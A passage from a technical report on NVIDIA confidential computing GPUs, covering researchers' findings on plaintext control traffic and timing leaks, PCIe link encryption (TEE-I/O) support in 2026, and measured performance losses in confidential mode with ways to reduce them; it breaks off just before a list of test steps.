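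The host can also change the pointers that show which command to read next. Gu and colleagues argue that an attacker could use them to reorder, repeat or skip commands. They read the exposed headers from memory, but they inferred this attack from the design and did not report carrying it out. If the counters work on this path as NVIDIA describes, a repeated or reordered command should fail its check, and the attacker could do little more than cause a crash.

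### Timing and completion signals

The driver also uses the GSP to move small amounts of data in and out of protected memory. The researchers timed all 4,394 of these transfers (453 reads and 3,941 writes) during one virtual machine's life. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, because sending the request took most of that time. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer, so a host that watches the queue could tell a large transfer from a small one.

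This leak is weak because it reveals only the approximate size of the driver's own transfers, and the researchers did not use it to recover any data. AES-GCM does not hide message length, so a host that can see the bounce buffer may be able to learn the size more directly.

The remaining gaps involve SEC2. Its queue and pointers are in plaintext in shared memory, so an attacker might direct it to a different list of commands. SEC2 would still check the list's signature, and Gu and colleagues expect it to reject any altered list. Its semaphores have no such protection, because SEC2 cannot encrypt what it sends back.

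This matters most for wiping memory. When the driver frees part of the GPU's memory, it divides the area into chunks and sends SEC2 a signed command to overwrite each one. SEC2 changes a semaphore as it finishes each chunk. The host can see when the semaphore changes and could forge a change, which might lead the driver to treat memory as wiped before it is. The likely damage is limited, since only one virtual machine uses the GPU at a time and a reset wipes everything before the next one gets it. The risk would be greater in a service that relied on wiping to separate different hospitals' data within the same virtual machine.

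Gu and colleagues suspect that NVIDIA plans to encrypt the wiping commands later. Earlier drivers signed these commands with a key that SEC2 also used for other work. Newer drivers have two keys just for wiping, one for signing and one for encryption, but the drivers that the researchers examined did not use the encryption key.

### What remains unknown about CUDA

The CUDA path carries the weights, the prompts and the programs that process them, so it matters more to the medical company than the other five paths combined. It is also the hardest for outsiders to examine, because the software that controls it is closed-source.

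Gu and colleagues wrote a small test program that allocated GPU memory, copied data and started a computation. They saw the CUDA driver collect two sets of keys, one for SEC2 and one for the copy engines, and call OpenSSL to encrypt and decrypt. This is direct evidence that CUDA encrypts data before sending it, but it does not show that CUDA encrypts everything it should.

The rest of their account is, as they say, speculation. They expect large items, such as weights and program code, to go through the copy engines as described above. The settings for each computation, including the program's arguments and the number of parallel threads to start, are smaller but can also be sensitive. On an ordinary GPU, the CPU sends these settings in plaintext. The researchers think that in confidential mode CUDA encrypts them and an engine such as SEC2 fetches them. They also think CUDA starts its work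 through something like the unified-memory driver's work-launch channels. This is plausible, since NVIDIA had the same problem to solve and the keys exist, but the researchers could not confirm it.

### Comparing the findings with NVIDIA's claim

On the H100 that Gu and colleagues tested, some of the traffic crossing the bus is not encrypted. SEC2's set-up commands are signed but readable, its semaphores are neither signed nor encrypted, and the GSP's command headers are in plaintext. Taken literally, then, two statements in the white paper are wrong for this GPU: that "Any request or response that enters or exits the GPU must be encrypted," and that the bounce buffer contains only encrypted data.

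The claim holds up much better for the contents of the traffic. On the five paths that they could inspect, the researchers found no user data in plaintext and no way to change a command's contents undetected. Gu and colleagues conclude in their conference slides that NVIDIA secures bulk data "but not always the context around it". This is somewhat reassuring for a customer who wants to stop an operator from copying weights or reading prompts, but the most important path, CUDA, is closed, so its security must be taken partly on trust. A customer who also needs to hide when the GPU is busy, or what kind of work it is doing, should assume that the host can find out.

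Gu and colleagues propose that NVIDIA encrypt the GSP's queue headers and pointers as well as the contents, and do the same for SEC2's queue. For the timing leak, they suggest making every request take the same time or adding random delays. SEC2's semaphores are harder to fix, because a processor that cannot encrypt would need new hardware or help from another engine. The researchers reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team. They mention no reply, and the drivers they tested did not include the main recommended changes.

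A newer driver may have closed some of these gaps, but Gu and colleagues note that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs still sent encrypted data through bounce buffers with driver 590. The company should therefore plan for bounce buffers on either generation and ask NVIDIA which of the reported leaks remain in the driver it intends to use.

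## Encrypting the PCIe link in hardware

Bounce buffers exist because a confidential virtual machine blocks devices from its private memory. Two newer PCIe standards allow an exception for a device that the virtual machine has checked. Under Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), circuits at both ends of the link encrypt each packet as it leaves and check it as it arrives. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) sets the rules for admitting the device. The combination of these standards with CPU support is called TEE-I/O, and NVIDIA advertises Blackwell as the first GPU capable of it. A server needs other parts to use TEE-I/O, however, and several of them were unfinished in mid-2026.

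### Why the host cannot install the keys

IDE needs matching keys in the GPU and in the root port, which is the CPU's end of the PCIe link. The host's operating system normally configures PCIe devices, but if it installed the keys, it would know them, and the customer would have to trust the operator again.

TDISP gives the job to a TEE security manager, a trusted component supplied by the CPU maker. The GPU has its own counterpart, the device security manager. In *Merge tag 'tsm-for-6.19'*, the message that introduced this code to the Linux kernel, Williams explains that Linux could have left the keys to an ordinary driver if encrypting the link were the only aim. But a confidential virtual machine also needs confirmation that the device is genuine, and it cannot rely on the host for that. A TEE security manager is also needed in practice, because only one of the CPU architectures that Linux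 supports here has a published way for an operating system to install keys in the root port.

### Admitting a GPU step by step

The Linux patches for AMD, Intel and Arm processors follow much the same sequence:

1. The host asks the CPU's security manager to connect to the GPU. The two security managers run an SPDM handshake, in which the GPU identifies itself and both sides agree on session keys. The host carries the messages through a mailbox in the GPU's configuration registers, but never learns the keys.
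2. The CPU's security manager sends the IDE keys to the GPU over this session and installs matching keys in the root port. The hardware can now encrypt the link.
3. The host assigns the GPU to the confidential virtual machine, which locks it. The GPU must now keep its security settings fixed, and it enters an error state if anyone changes them.
4. The virtual machine examines the GPU's certificate, its firmware measurements and a report of the address ranges it uses.
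5. If the evidence satisfies the customer's policy, the virtual machine accepts the GPU.
6. The virtual machine loads the GPU's driver, and the GPU can read and write private memory directly.

The lock in step 3 prevents the operator from changing the configuration after showing the customer a safe one. Suppose the medical company has checked its GPU, and the operator then tries to move one of the GPU's address ranges to intercept the summaries. The GPU stops operating confidentially with the virtual machine, so the company loses service but its data isn't exposed.

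Each packet carries a bit called T, which is 1 if the packet belongs to a confidential virtual machine. According to the kernel patch *Add Device Security (TVM Guest) operations support*, the two security managers don't let a locked device send packets with T set to 1 until the device has been accepted.

The evidence in step 4 may reach the virtual machine through the host, which could replace it. Arm's draft, *coco/TSM* (2026), guards against this by checking hashes of the certificate, report and measurements before enabling direct memory access.

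Direct access also requires an IOMMU that the hypervisor cannot reprogram. Otherwise a hostile hypervisor could direct the GPU to the wrong part of memory, or give another device access to the company's weights. On Intel processors, the CPU's security manager therefore controls a trusted part of the IOMMU's settings.

The new sequence will probably change how customers start their machines. Today the NVIDIA driver loads before attestation and takes part in it. *PCI/TSM* (Kardashevskiy, 2026) describes AMD's version, in which the virtual machine locks and accepts the device before loading its driver. A customer who wants to check the GPU before giving it access to private memory will need a verifier that works without that driver.

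### What direct access removes

With TEE-I/O, the GPU fetches the company's weights directly from private memory, and the hardware encrypts them in transit. This removes the software encryption, the extra copy and the shared buffer, and frees CPU cores for other work.

The change could also lift some programming restrictions, such as the ban on pinning memory a program has already allocated, though NVIDIA would still have to update its driver.

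Some of the leaks that Gu and colleagues found on the H100 could also close, because a driver written for TEE-I/O could keep command headers, queue pointers and completion signals in private memory. TDISP lets the virtual machine treat as private any control registers that the GPU's report lists as private. Kardashevskiy mentions a test device whose main function has no private registers, so customers can't assume that every device uses this protection fully.

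IDE leaves some information visible to an interposer on the bus. At least part of each packet's header stays readable so that PCIe switches can route the packet, and the interposer can also see packet sizes and timing. Someone watching the link could still tell when the medical company's service is busy.

### What it adds to the trusted computing base

The largest addition is the GPU's access to the virtual machine's private memory. A compromised GPU can already read the weights and prompts sent to it, but the bounce buffer keeps it out of the rest of the virtual machine. Once the virtual machine accepts it under TDISP, it might read the private key for the hospitals' connections or change the program that checks their identity. A flaw in the GPU's firmware would therefore do more damage, so checking it before acceptance matters more.

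The customer also depends on new functions in the CPU: encryption circuits in the root port, the trusted part of the IOMMU, and code in the security manager that handles SPDM and IDE. With bounce buffers, the driver inside the virtual machine holds the session keys for its traffic with the GPU, while under TEE-I/O, the link keys are held in hardware and firmware that the customer cannot inspect. A customer of TDX or SEV-SNP already relies on the same CPU maker's firmware to protect the virtual machine, which limits the additional trust required, but every new function adds ways for that firmware to fail.

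A PCIe switch between the CPU and the GPU does not need the encryption keys. Linux sets up what the standard calls a selective stream, in which only the root port and the GPU encrypt and decrypt the packets they exchange. The switch still has to forward these packets correctly, a feature that Nertney and Mandakolathur call IDE flow-through.

On balance, TEE-I/O protects better against a hostile operator because it leaves less traffic in memory that the operator can read. It is worse for a customer who distrusts the GPU, but such a customer has little reason to put plaintext weights on it.

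### Intel TDX Connect and AMD SEV-TIO

Intel calls its version TDX Connect, and AMD calls its version SEV-TIO. The main difference is where the CPU's security manager runs. AMD puts it on the Platform Security Processor, a small separate processor inside the CPU package. Intel uses its TDX module, software that already manages confidential virtual machines and runs on the main CPU cores in a protected mode.

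An SPDM handshake takes a long time by processor standards, and the host needs its cores back to respond to other events. *PCI/TSM* (Xu, 2026) describes extensions to Intel's TDX module that let the host interrupt these long operations and resume them later. The module also needs extra memory for them.

The choice should have little effect on transfer speed, since both security managers only install keys and approve settings, while the PCIe hardware encrypts the data. The choice does affect maintenance, because Intel customers must follow security updates for the TDX module and AMD customers must follow those for the security processor. The right update can also depend on the CPU. Gao (2026) notes in *coco/tdx-host* that version 1.5 of the TDX module runs on Sapphire Rapids Xeons, while the newer Granite Rapids needs version 2.0.

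The two makers were at different stages in Linux by the middle of 2026:

| Stage | AMD SEV-TIO | Intel TDX Connect |
|---|---|---|
| Host sets up link encryption | In Linux 6.19, February 2026 | Patches posted in March 2026, still under discussion in July |
| Virtual machine locks and accepts a device | Patches posted in February 2026 | Not part of the March patches |
| Hypervisor supports direct access to private memory | A later stage of AMD's plan | Not part of the March patches |
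| Virtual machine checks certificates and measurements | The last stage of AMD's plan | Not part of the March patches |

### What works in 2026

Linux 6.19, released on 8 February 2026, lets the host authenticate a PCIe device and encrypt its link, according to Williams. It contains only a skeleton of the functions that a confidential virtual machine would need to take part, and of three vendors' implementations, it includes only AMD's. Kernel Newbies' *Linux 6.19 was released on Sunday, 8 February 2026* (2026) therefore overstates the new feature by describing it as encrypting communication between PCIe devices and confidential virtual machines.

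Link encryption alone adds little protection to a confidential GPU that still uses a bounce buffer, because the weights and prompts crossing the bus are already encrypted. IDE would hide the remaining plaintext, such as command headers, from an interposer, but the host could still read it in shared memory.

Kardashevskiy posted the next stage for AMD later that month. In the instructions, an administrator locks a device and accepts it by writing to two files, after which direct access to encrypted memory "should work right away". The instructions apply to AMD's own development version of Linux, which includes host changes that the standard kernel did not yet have. AMD left checking certificates and measurements until last, so a virtual machine with only the earlier stages can accept a device but needs another way to determine whether the device is trustworthy.

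Intel was further behind. Xu aimed the March patches at Linux 7.1 and called that target "quite aggressive". Gao records that in May kernel developers accepted one small part, a software stand-in for the security device that TDX lacks. But developers were still discussing the March version on 4 July, as replies in the thread *coco/tdx-host: Introduce a "tdx_host" device* show. Linux 7.1 was due in June at the usual pace of releases, so the full set probably missed it.

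NVIDIA's documents are inconsistent about whether Blackwell GPUs can already use PCIe link encryption. In the August 2025 white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur present TDISP and IDE as an alternative to bounce buffers on Blackwell, for one GPU or several, given a compatible CPU and "supported firmware and driver releases". They later write that systems with B100 and B200 GPUs can use the method "in the future". The driver 580 release notes resolve the question for that month, because every single-GPU mode listed, on Hopper or Blackwell, has "with a Bounce Buffer" in its name. The host kernels those notes require also predate link encryption in Linux.

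In June 2026, Verma and Drean tested B300 and H200 servers under Intel TDX with a newer driver, 595, and all traffic between the CPU and the GPUs still went through bounce buffers (*How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, 2026). They work at Tinfoil, which sells confidential AI services and so had good reason to use a faster method if one had been available. They wrote that TEE-I/O was still waiting for support in software such as the Linux kernel.

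Support may have advanced since the summer, and a cloud provider can run a modified kernel before the standard one is ready. But for anyone planning a service at the end of 2026, it is safer to assume bounce buffers until the provider shows otherwise. Owners of Hopper GPUs are unlikely to get an upgrade, because NVIDIA offers the method only for Blackwell.

### How much faster it might be

Nertney and Mandakolathur say that inline encryption performs better than bounce buffers, but give no figure. Verma and Drean expect it to close much of the performance gap between confidential and ordinary mode, but their measurements cannot confirm this because none of them used TEE-I/O.

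Their transfer speeds do allow a rough estimate of how long a model takes to load. On a B300 in confidential mode, the faster of two ways to copy data to the GPU reached 15 GB/s. With confidential computing off, the best speed was 55.7 GB/s. The medical company's 70 GB of weights would load in 4.7 seconds in confidential mode and 1.3 seconds with it off. TEE-I/O is unlikely to exceed 55.7 GB/s, since the CPU must still encrypt its memory. Saving about three seconds each time the service starts is hardly worth buying a new server, but the upgrade might be worthwhile for a company that loads terabytes of weights several times an hour.

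The larger gain would have to come from the many small exchanges during decode, and it is much harder to predict. Verma and Drean found that most of the extra delay in starting GPU work came from preparation before the encryption, which they could not explain. TEE-I/O should remove this preparation if it exists to serve the bounce buffer, but the delay could remain if the preparation comes from NVIDIA's firmware. Traffic between GPUs will not benefit, because it travels over NVLink.

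### What to check before buying

A server can fall back to bounce buffers because one component lacks support, so a buyer needs an answer for each:

| Component | What to ask or check |
|---|---|
| CPU | Does this exact model support TDX Connect or SEV-TIO? Support for TDX or SEV-SNP is not enough. |
| CPU firmware | Is the feature present in the TDX module or AMD's security firmware, and has the server maker enabled it? |
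| PCIe switch | Does it support IDE flow-through? |
| GPU | Does NVIDIA list TDISP for this model, firmware and driver together? |
| Host kernel | Does it include link encryption and direct access to private memory for this CPU? |
| Guest kernel | Can it lock, check and accept a device, and will it then stop using the bounce buffer? |

The number of encrypted links a server supports also needs checking, because each link uses a slot in the GPU, in the root port and in the host bridge, the part of the CPU that connects a group of root ports. Linux shows how many slots a host bridge has left in the file `available_secure_streams`. On Intel servers, *coco/tdx-host* (Xu, 2026) takes the maximum from a firmware table called KEYP, which the server maker must supply correctly. A server with eight GPUs needs at least eight encrypted links, and more if other devices also use IDE.

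A kernel new enough to include this feature may still have been built with it turned off. Red Hat's *New configs in drivers/pci*, a review of new kernel options, lists the option for this code, `PCI_TSM`, as "n" (off). The guest kernel matters just as much, because Linux normally forces confidential virtual machines to use bounce buffers, and Kardashevskiy's patches had to remove that rule for accepted devices.

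On an AMD host, an administrator can confirm link encryption by running `lspci`, which shows the word "secure" for both the root port and the device, according to *PCI/TSM: Enabling core infrastructure*. A cloud customer cannot run this test and would have to trust the operator's report of the result. The customer can instead check inside the virtual machine, whose kernel the CPU has measured. If the GPU's entry under `/sys/bus/pci/devices` has no `tsm` directory, that kernel cannot admit the GPU through TDISP. If the directory is there, the customer still has to confirm that the GPU has reached the run state and that NVIDIA's driver uses direct access.

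## Predicting and reducing the slowdown on one GPU

Researchers have measured performance losses from confidential mode on a single GPU ranging from 0 to 88%. The computation itself accounts for almost none of this. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) ran large matrix multiplications on a B300 at 1,574 trillion operations per second in ordinary mode and 1,570 trillion in confidential mode. A chain of 96,000 multiplications that needed nothing from the CPU took 7.03 seconds in ordinary mode and 7.04 in confidential mode. Only a GPU memory test showed a clear difference, a 9% drop that Yin and Wang don't explain.

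The slowdown comes from traffic between the CPU and the GPU. Copies take longer, and so does each submission of work to the GPU. Copies that would normally run in the background also make the CPU wait, which leaves the GPU idle until the CPU sends more work. Programs that communicate constantly between the two can lose most of their speed, but the loss is small if they rarely do so.

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured this slowdown on a server with Intel Xeon processors and eight B200s. They work at Confidential.ai, a confidential computing vendor. They ran each workload twice on the same host, GPU and disks, once in an ordinary virtual machine with confidential mode off and once in a TDX virtual machine with it on. The measured slowdown therefore includes the effects of both TDX and the GPU's protections. Comparisons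 between the models they tested are less reliable because they collected the data over several weeks with several software versions.

### Copying data over PCIe

In confidential mode, the B200 received large blocks of data from the CPU at about 10 GB/s. A single CPU core does the encryption for each GPU, which took about three-quarters of that core's time. Giving the program more threads did not help, and with 16 threads the speed fell to 5.4 GB/s. Combining small copies into larger ones saves a lot of time, because a 4 KB copy took about 31 microseconds and a 64 KB copy, sixteen times as large, took only about 35.

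Yin and Wang got faster transfers by opening more CUDA contexts. On an RTX PRO 6000, one context copied data at about 5 GB/s, and 24 contexts together reached about 35 GB/s. Adding CUDA streams within one context did not speed up transfers.

For Hopper, the lowest speed comes from Tan, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *PipeLLM*, a study from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Northeastern University. These are the main results for copies from the CPU to the GPU:

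| Measured by | GPU | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | H100 | 55.3 GB/s | 5.8 GB/s |
| Yin and Wang | H200 | 55.3 GB/s | 10.0 GB/s |
| Asad and Grunseid, first test | B200 | Not given | 10.2 GB/s |
| Asad and Grunseid, second test | B200 | 51.6 GB/s | 3.5 GB/s |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | 55.5 GB/s | 11.3 GB/s |
| Verma and Drean, pinned memory | B300 | 55.7 GB/s | 4–11 GB/s |
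| Verma and Drean, unpinned memory | B300 | 19.2 GB/s | 15.0 GB/s |

Asad and Grunseid do not explain why their two B200 results differ by a factor of three. The most likely reason is that the tests used different kinds of CPU memory. The second test reached 51.6 GB/s in ordinary mode, far more than unpinned memory reached on the B300, so it probably used pinned memory, which is slow and erratic in confidential mode. The size of the copies or the number of GPUs in the virtual machine may also have differed. At the two confidential-mode speeds, copying the medical company's 70 GB of weights at start-up would take 7 or 20 seconds.

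In the table, unpinned memory was also faster than pinned memory in confidential mode, contrary to the usual advice to pin memory. Verma and Drean suspect that NVIDIA has not optimised the pinned path for this mode.

### The cost of a submission

A running model copies very little data per token, so most of the time PCIe speed is not what limits it. The number of submissions matters more. On the B200, starting one small GPU program took 3.45 microseconds in ordinary mode and 15.7 in confidential mode, a difference of about 12 microseconds. Waiting for the GPU to finish took no longer than before. Asad and Grunseid therefore propose a simple model:

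added time per decode step ≈ submissions per step × 12 microseconds

The share of speed lost then depends on how long a step normally takes:

loss = added time ÷ (ordinary step time + added time)

Suppose the medical company's model takes 22 milliseconds (ms) per step and its software makes 185 submissions in that time. The added time is about 2.3 ms, so the service loses 9% of its speed. A small model with a 5 ms step would lose 31% with the same number of submissions. Larger batches reduce the percentage lost because each step takes longer and produces more tokens, while the added time stays about the same.

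The number of submissions depends on the software. In eager mode, the CPU submits each operation separately. A CUDA graph is a recorded sequence of GPU work that the CPU can start with a single submission. Serving programs, which manage users' requests and run the model, often record only parts of each step. vLLM, for example, splits its graphs at every attention layer, so it still makes many submissions per token.

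### How well the prediction holds

Asad and Grunseid tested the formula with a small program that imitates the decode phase of a 36-layer model, without any serving software. It makes 181 submissions per step in eager mode. The formula predicts that confidential mode adds 2.2 ms per step, but the step grew by 3.7 ms, from 2.64 to 6.36 ms. Each submission therefore added about 20 microseconds instead of 12. Even if the GPU had done no work during the submissions, the measured time per submission would account for a step of only 5.3 ms. When the program recorded the whole step as one graph, the step took 2.50 ms in ordinary mode and 2.59 ms in confidential mode. The experiment is good evidence that submissions cause the slowdown, but it also shows that the time each one adds is not constant.

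Other measurements support a figure higher than 12 microseconds. Each submission on Verma and Drean's B300 took 7.4 microseconds in ordinary mode and 26 in confidential mode, a difference of almost 19. Asad and Grunseid call 12 a minimum, and measured about 31 microseconds per submission in a virtual machine with eight GPUs. A range of 12 to 20 microseconds is safer for planning on one GPU, and raises the medical company's expected loss from 9% to as much as 14%.

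The formula was also compared with vLLM running a 9-billion-parameter model for eight simultaneous requests. Confidential mode cut vLLM's speed from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. Each step produces eight tokens, so the time per step rose by 2.28 ms, from 4.51 to 6.79 ms. Dividing that increase by the extra time per submission gives about 185 submissions, which is reported to be exactly the number vLLM makes per step.

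This agreement confirms little, because the paper calculates the 185 from the measured slowdown and shows no separate count. The paper later uses the same vLLM result as an example of a different problem, copies that block the CPU, so some of the 2.28 ms probably comes from those copies.

In eager mode, the same model fell from 246 to 127 tokens per second, so each step took about 30 ms longer. At 12 to 20 microseconds per submission, that delay would require 1,500 to 2,500 submissions. That number is plausible for software that starts every small operation separately, but nobody counted the submissions.

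### Lost overlap

The formula also fails to predict much larger losses. Asad and Grunseid measured a throughput loss of 2% on one single-GPU B200 workload and 39% on another, although both used CUDA graphs or a similar set-up. The difference came mainly from whether the serving program overlapped its work.

After each decode step, the CPU needs a copy of the token the GPU generated for each user. In ordinary mode, the serving program starts copying these tokens in the background and immediately prepares the next step, so the GPU has new work as soon as it finishes. In confidential mode, the copy call doesn't return until the data has gone through the bounce buffer. The program can't prepare the next step while it waits, so the GPU runs out of work.

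Tan and colleagues had already seen calls block in this way on the H100. When a program requested a 32 MB copy to the GPU, the call returned after 1.4 microseconds in ordinary mode and 5,252 microseconds in confidential mode. The token copies are much smaller, but they happen at every step and delay everything after them.

The following table shows the time per token for each user at 64 requests on the B200 and 128 requests on the B300. Asad and Grunseid measured the B200, and Yin and Wang measured the B300.

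| GPU and model | Overlap | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200, Nemotron, 120 billion parameters | Off | 21.8 ms | 22.2 ms | 2% |
| B200, Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | On | 5.5 ms | 8.3 ms | 39% |
| B300, Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | Off | 26.6 ms | 26.9 ms | 1% |
| B300, Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | On | 23.6 ms | 31.1 ms | 21% |

The two B200 workloads differed in model as well as in overlap, and the same delay slows a small, fast model by a larger percentage. But the delay was also about seven times longer with overlap on, at 2.8 ms instead of 0.4 ms. The B300 comparison isolates the effect of overlap better because it used one model throughout, and it also suggests that overlap increases the slowdown.

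GPU activity on the B200 also fits this explanation. With overlap on, the 8-billion-parameter model kept the GPU busy 74% of the time in ordinary mode and 57% in confidential mode. Power use fell from 687 to 543 watts. If a confidential GPU draws less power than expected under full load, it may therefore be waiting for the CPU.

Yin and Wang first attributed the B300's slowdown to six small copies that vLLM makes to the GPU at every step. In a profiler, each copy took 1.39 ms instead of 0.03 ms, which accounts for 8.1 of the 8.7 ms that confidential mode added to a step in that test. But combining some of the copies saved only 1 ms, and reusing their memory saved nothing. Only a change in scheduling helped much. A profiler's time for a call includes any waiting, so the CPU probably got stuck during these copies for some other reason. Yin and Wang's estimate that each crossing takes about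 330 microseconds is doubtful for the same reason. In their own tests, a 32-byte copy back from the GPU took only 40 microseconds.

### Restoring the overlap

The simplest remedy is to turn overlap off, which vLLM does with the option `--no-async-scheduling`. On the B300, this raised the 27-billion-parameter model's speed in confidential mode from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. The best speed in ordinary mode was 4,522, so this recovered 57% of the loss. The remaining gap, 9% of the best ordinary speed, is the usual slowdown from working without overlap, since turning overlap off slowed ordinary mode almost as much.

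Turning off overlap does not always help. On an H200 in confidential mode, vLLM ran at about 3,100 tokens per second with overlap on or off, without the usual 10% gain from overlap. On the B300, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, still lost about 5% with overlap off, because it exchanges more small messages with the CPU.

A better remedy is to have a separate CPU thread request the tokens and wait for the copy while the main thread prepares the next step. The copy takes as long as before, but it no longer holds up the GPU. Asad and Grunseid report that this cut the time per token on a single GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 ms, about the same as in ordinary mode.

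Yin and Wang wrote a version for vLLM in about 30 lines of code. At 512 requests on the B300, it reached 5,518 tokens per second, compared with 5,026 for standard vLLM in confidential mode and 6,020 in ordinary mode. The same idea gave a 6 to 7% gain on an H200, so the method clearly works, but the size of the B300 gain is less certain because they had to return the hardware before they could repeat the test.

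NVIDIA lists the worker thread among its changes to SGLang, another serving program. It also extended SGLang's CUDA graphs to prefill and changed how a companion library picks the fastest version of each GPU program. With fixes of this kind, Asad and Grunseid ran a 72-billion-parameter model on one B200 and measured differences of −0.2% to 0.6% as they raised the load from 1 to 32 requests. They base their claim that one GPU can lose less than 1% on these measurements.

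That claim needs two qualifications. A second set of tests covered ten combinations of prompt and answer length, and the median loss was 1.2%. The worst was 6.5%, for prompts of 4,096 tokens and answers of 1,024. Each step also takes a long time in a model of this size, which hides small delays. The medical company could reasonably expect to lose a few per cent on patched software, but a company with a much smaller model should measure its own loss.

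### Benchmarks on Hopper

Older tests on Hopper gave both smaller and larger slowdowns. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) tested three models on an H100 and an H200 with an early version of vLLM. Several of the team, including Yin, work at Phala, which sells confidential AI services. With one request at a time, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters ran 7% slower on the H100 and 9% slower on the H200, which adds less than 1 ms per token in both cases. The wait for the first token grew by about a fifth.

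Zhu and colleagues concluded that the slowdown shrinks as models grow, because their 70-billion-parameter model showed no slowdown on the H100 and 2% on the H200. Verma and Drean reported a similar pattern on an H200 in 2026, with a slowdown of 8% for an 8-billion-parameter model and 1% for one with 70 billion. The trend is real, but Zhu and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter result exaggerates it. They compressed the weights to 4 bits with software that ran at only 2.5 tokens per second, or 400 ms per token, although the GPU's memory bandwidth would allow more than 100 tokens per second. A delay of a few milliseconds would be negligible next to 400 ms, so a well-tuned model of the same size could slow down noticeably more.

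In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, a team at Mozilla tested a rented Google Cloud machine. They reported throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% as percentages of the lower, confidential speed. As percentages of ordinary speed, the usual way to state a loss, the gaps are 15.0% and 17.5%. The team also increased the number of simultaneous requests to find each machine's limit. With a 30-billion-parameter model, throughput stopped rising at 32 requests on the confidential machine and at 40 on the ordinary one. At 32 requests, the typical wait for a first token was 20.8 seconds on the confidential machine and 2.9 seconds on the ordinary one. A service near its limit can therefore become unusable in confidential mode even though its throughput falls by less than a fifth.

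*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest slowdown figures for a model that fits on one GPU. It gives throughput differences of 62.8% for one request and 35.0% for a batch of 64, for an 8-billion-parameter model served on an H200 with NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM. These also seem to be percentages of the confidential speed, since the time between tokens rose by 35.2% at the larger batch, which corresponds to a throughput loss of 26%. On the same reading, the loss for one request was 39%.

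Even after this correction, the losses Schambach and colleagues measured are several times those Zhu and colleagues measured with a model of the same size. Schambach and colleagues compressed the weights to 8 bits and used a faster serving program, which shortens each step, so any fixed delay takes up a larger share of it. Their version of TensorRT-LLM dates from early 2025 and may have lacked NVIDIA's later fixes. In 2026, Verma and Drean measured losses as low as about 1% with a newer version on Blackwell. Benchmark results for confidential mode therefore depend largely on the serving software and go out of date when it changes.

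### When the model does not fit in GPU memory

The largest slowdowns occur when a service keeps moving weights or users' key-value caches between the CPU and the GPU. Tan and colleagues ran OPT-66B, which has 132 GB of weights, on an H100 with 80 GB of memory, so the program kept some layers in CPU memory and copied them to the GPU whenever it needed them. Confidential mode cut throughput by 83 to 88%. It cut throughput by 33 to 53% for OPT-30B, whose weights fit on the GPU but whose caches overflow it under heavy load.

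Moving whole models has a similar effect. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) reports that when one GPU switched between models, throughput was 45 to 70% higher in ordinary mode than in confidential mode. Confidential mode therefore reduced throughput by 31 to 41%.

PipeLLM, built by Tan and colleagues, reduces the encryption delay by encrypting each block before the program asks for it. It encrypts the block afresh for each transfer. A program might also avoid the delay by keeping the encrypted weights in CPU memory and sending the same ciphertext each time, but the host could then recognise repeated data, and the GPU would have to accept old messages, which would make replay attacks possible.

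To do this, PipeLLM has to predict both which block will be sent next and the counter value that will be used to send it. Predicting the block is fairly easy, because a model uses its layers in the same order for every token and serving programs follow simple rules for moving caches. Predicting the counter value is harder, because every small copy made before the block is sent also advances the counter.

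Suppose the counter is at 1, and PipeLLM has encrypted blocks A, B and C with the values 1, 2 and 3. The program requests C first, so PipeLLM holds the request. The program then requests A, and PipeLLM sends it, which moves the counter to 2. If the program now waits for both transfers to finish, PipeLLM sends a one-byte dummy message to use up the value 2, discards its encrypted copy of B, and sends C. If the counter had already passed 3, PipeLLM would have had to encrypt C again.

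In this example, both the dummy and the discarded copy of B use the value 2. If the host could read both, comparing them could reveal something about B. PipeLLM prevents this by keeping its predictions in private memory until it is ready to send them. It also write-protects each block after encrypting it. If the program tries to change the block, this triggers a fault, which signals that the encrypted copy is out of date.

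PipeLLM reduced the loss to less than 19.6% for models that did not fit on the GPU, and to between 5% and 14% for OPT-30B. When Tan and colleagues forced it to get the order wrong every time, performance fell by only 8.3%, because the GPU was usually busy while the CPU repaired the mistake. The dummy messages create a new side channel, through which the host can tell that the service is moving data and how often the predictions fail. Tan and colleagues do not know how much this could reveal. PipeLLM also intercepts calls inside NVIDIA's closed-source CUDA software, so an update could break it.

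For most services, it is simpler to avoid moving the data. The company can rent a GPU with more memory, compress the weights or limit the number of users per GPU. By default, vLLM copied almost every cache to CPU memory in case a user returned. Yin and Wang changed it to copy only data that it had already needed at least twice, which cut the volume from 2.3 GB to 2.3 MB and the wait for a first token on an RTX PRO 6000 from 1.6 to 0.5 seconds.

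### Loading and speculative decoding

Yin and Wang also sped up model loading. With vLLM's default method, a B300 in confidential mode took 287 seconds to load a model with 63 GB of weights. Using eight threads cut this to 57 seconds, and the fastsafetensors loader took 36 seconds. Their own loader, which spreads the copies over eight CUDA contexts opened in advance, took 8.4 seconds.

Their abstract describes this as a 34-fold slowdown, but they measured both times in confidential mode, so the 34-fold difference comes from using a better loader. They give no loading time for ordinary mode. At the 11.3 GB/s they measured for one context, copying 63 GB should take less than 6 seconds, so encryption can explain only a small part of the original 287 seconds. If a company finds loading slow, it makes sense to try another loader before blaming confidential mode.

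Speculative decoding also needs to be retested with confidential computing on. In this technique, the software guesses several tokens with little computation, and the main model checks them all at once. This normally speeds up the answer, but it adds exchanges between the CPU and the GPU. On one Blackwell GPU, Verma and Drean found that speculative decoding raised confidential computing's performance loss from 21–26% to about 70%. It may still be worth using if the speedup is large enough, which depends on how many guesses are right.

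### How to measure the loss

The published results vary too much to replace a test with the company's own model. A fair test needs these steps:

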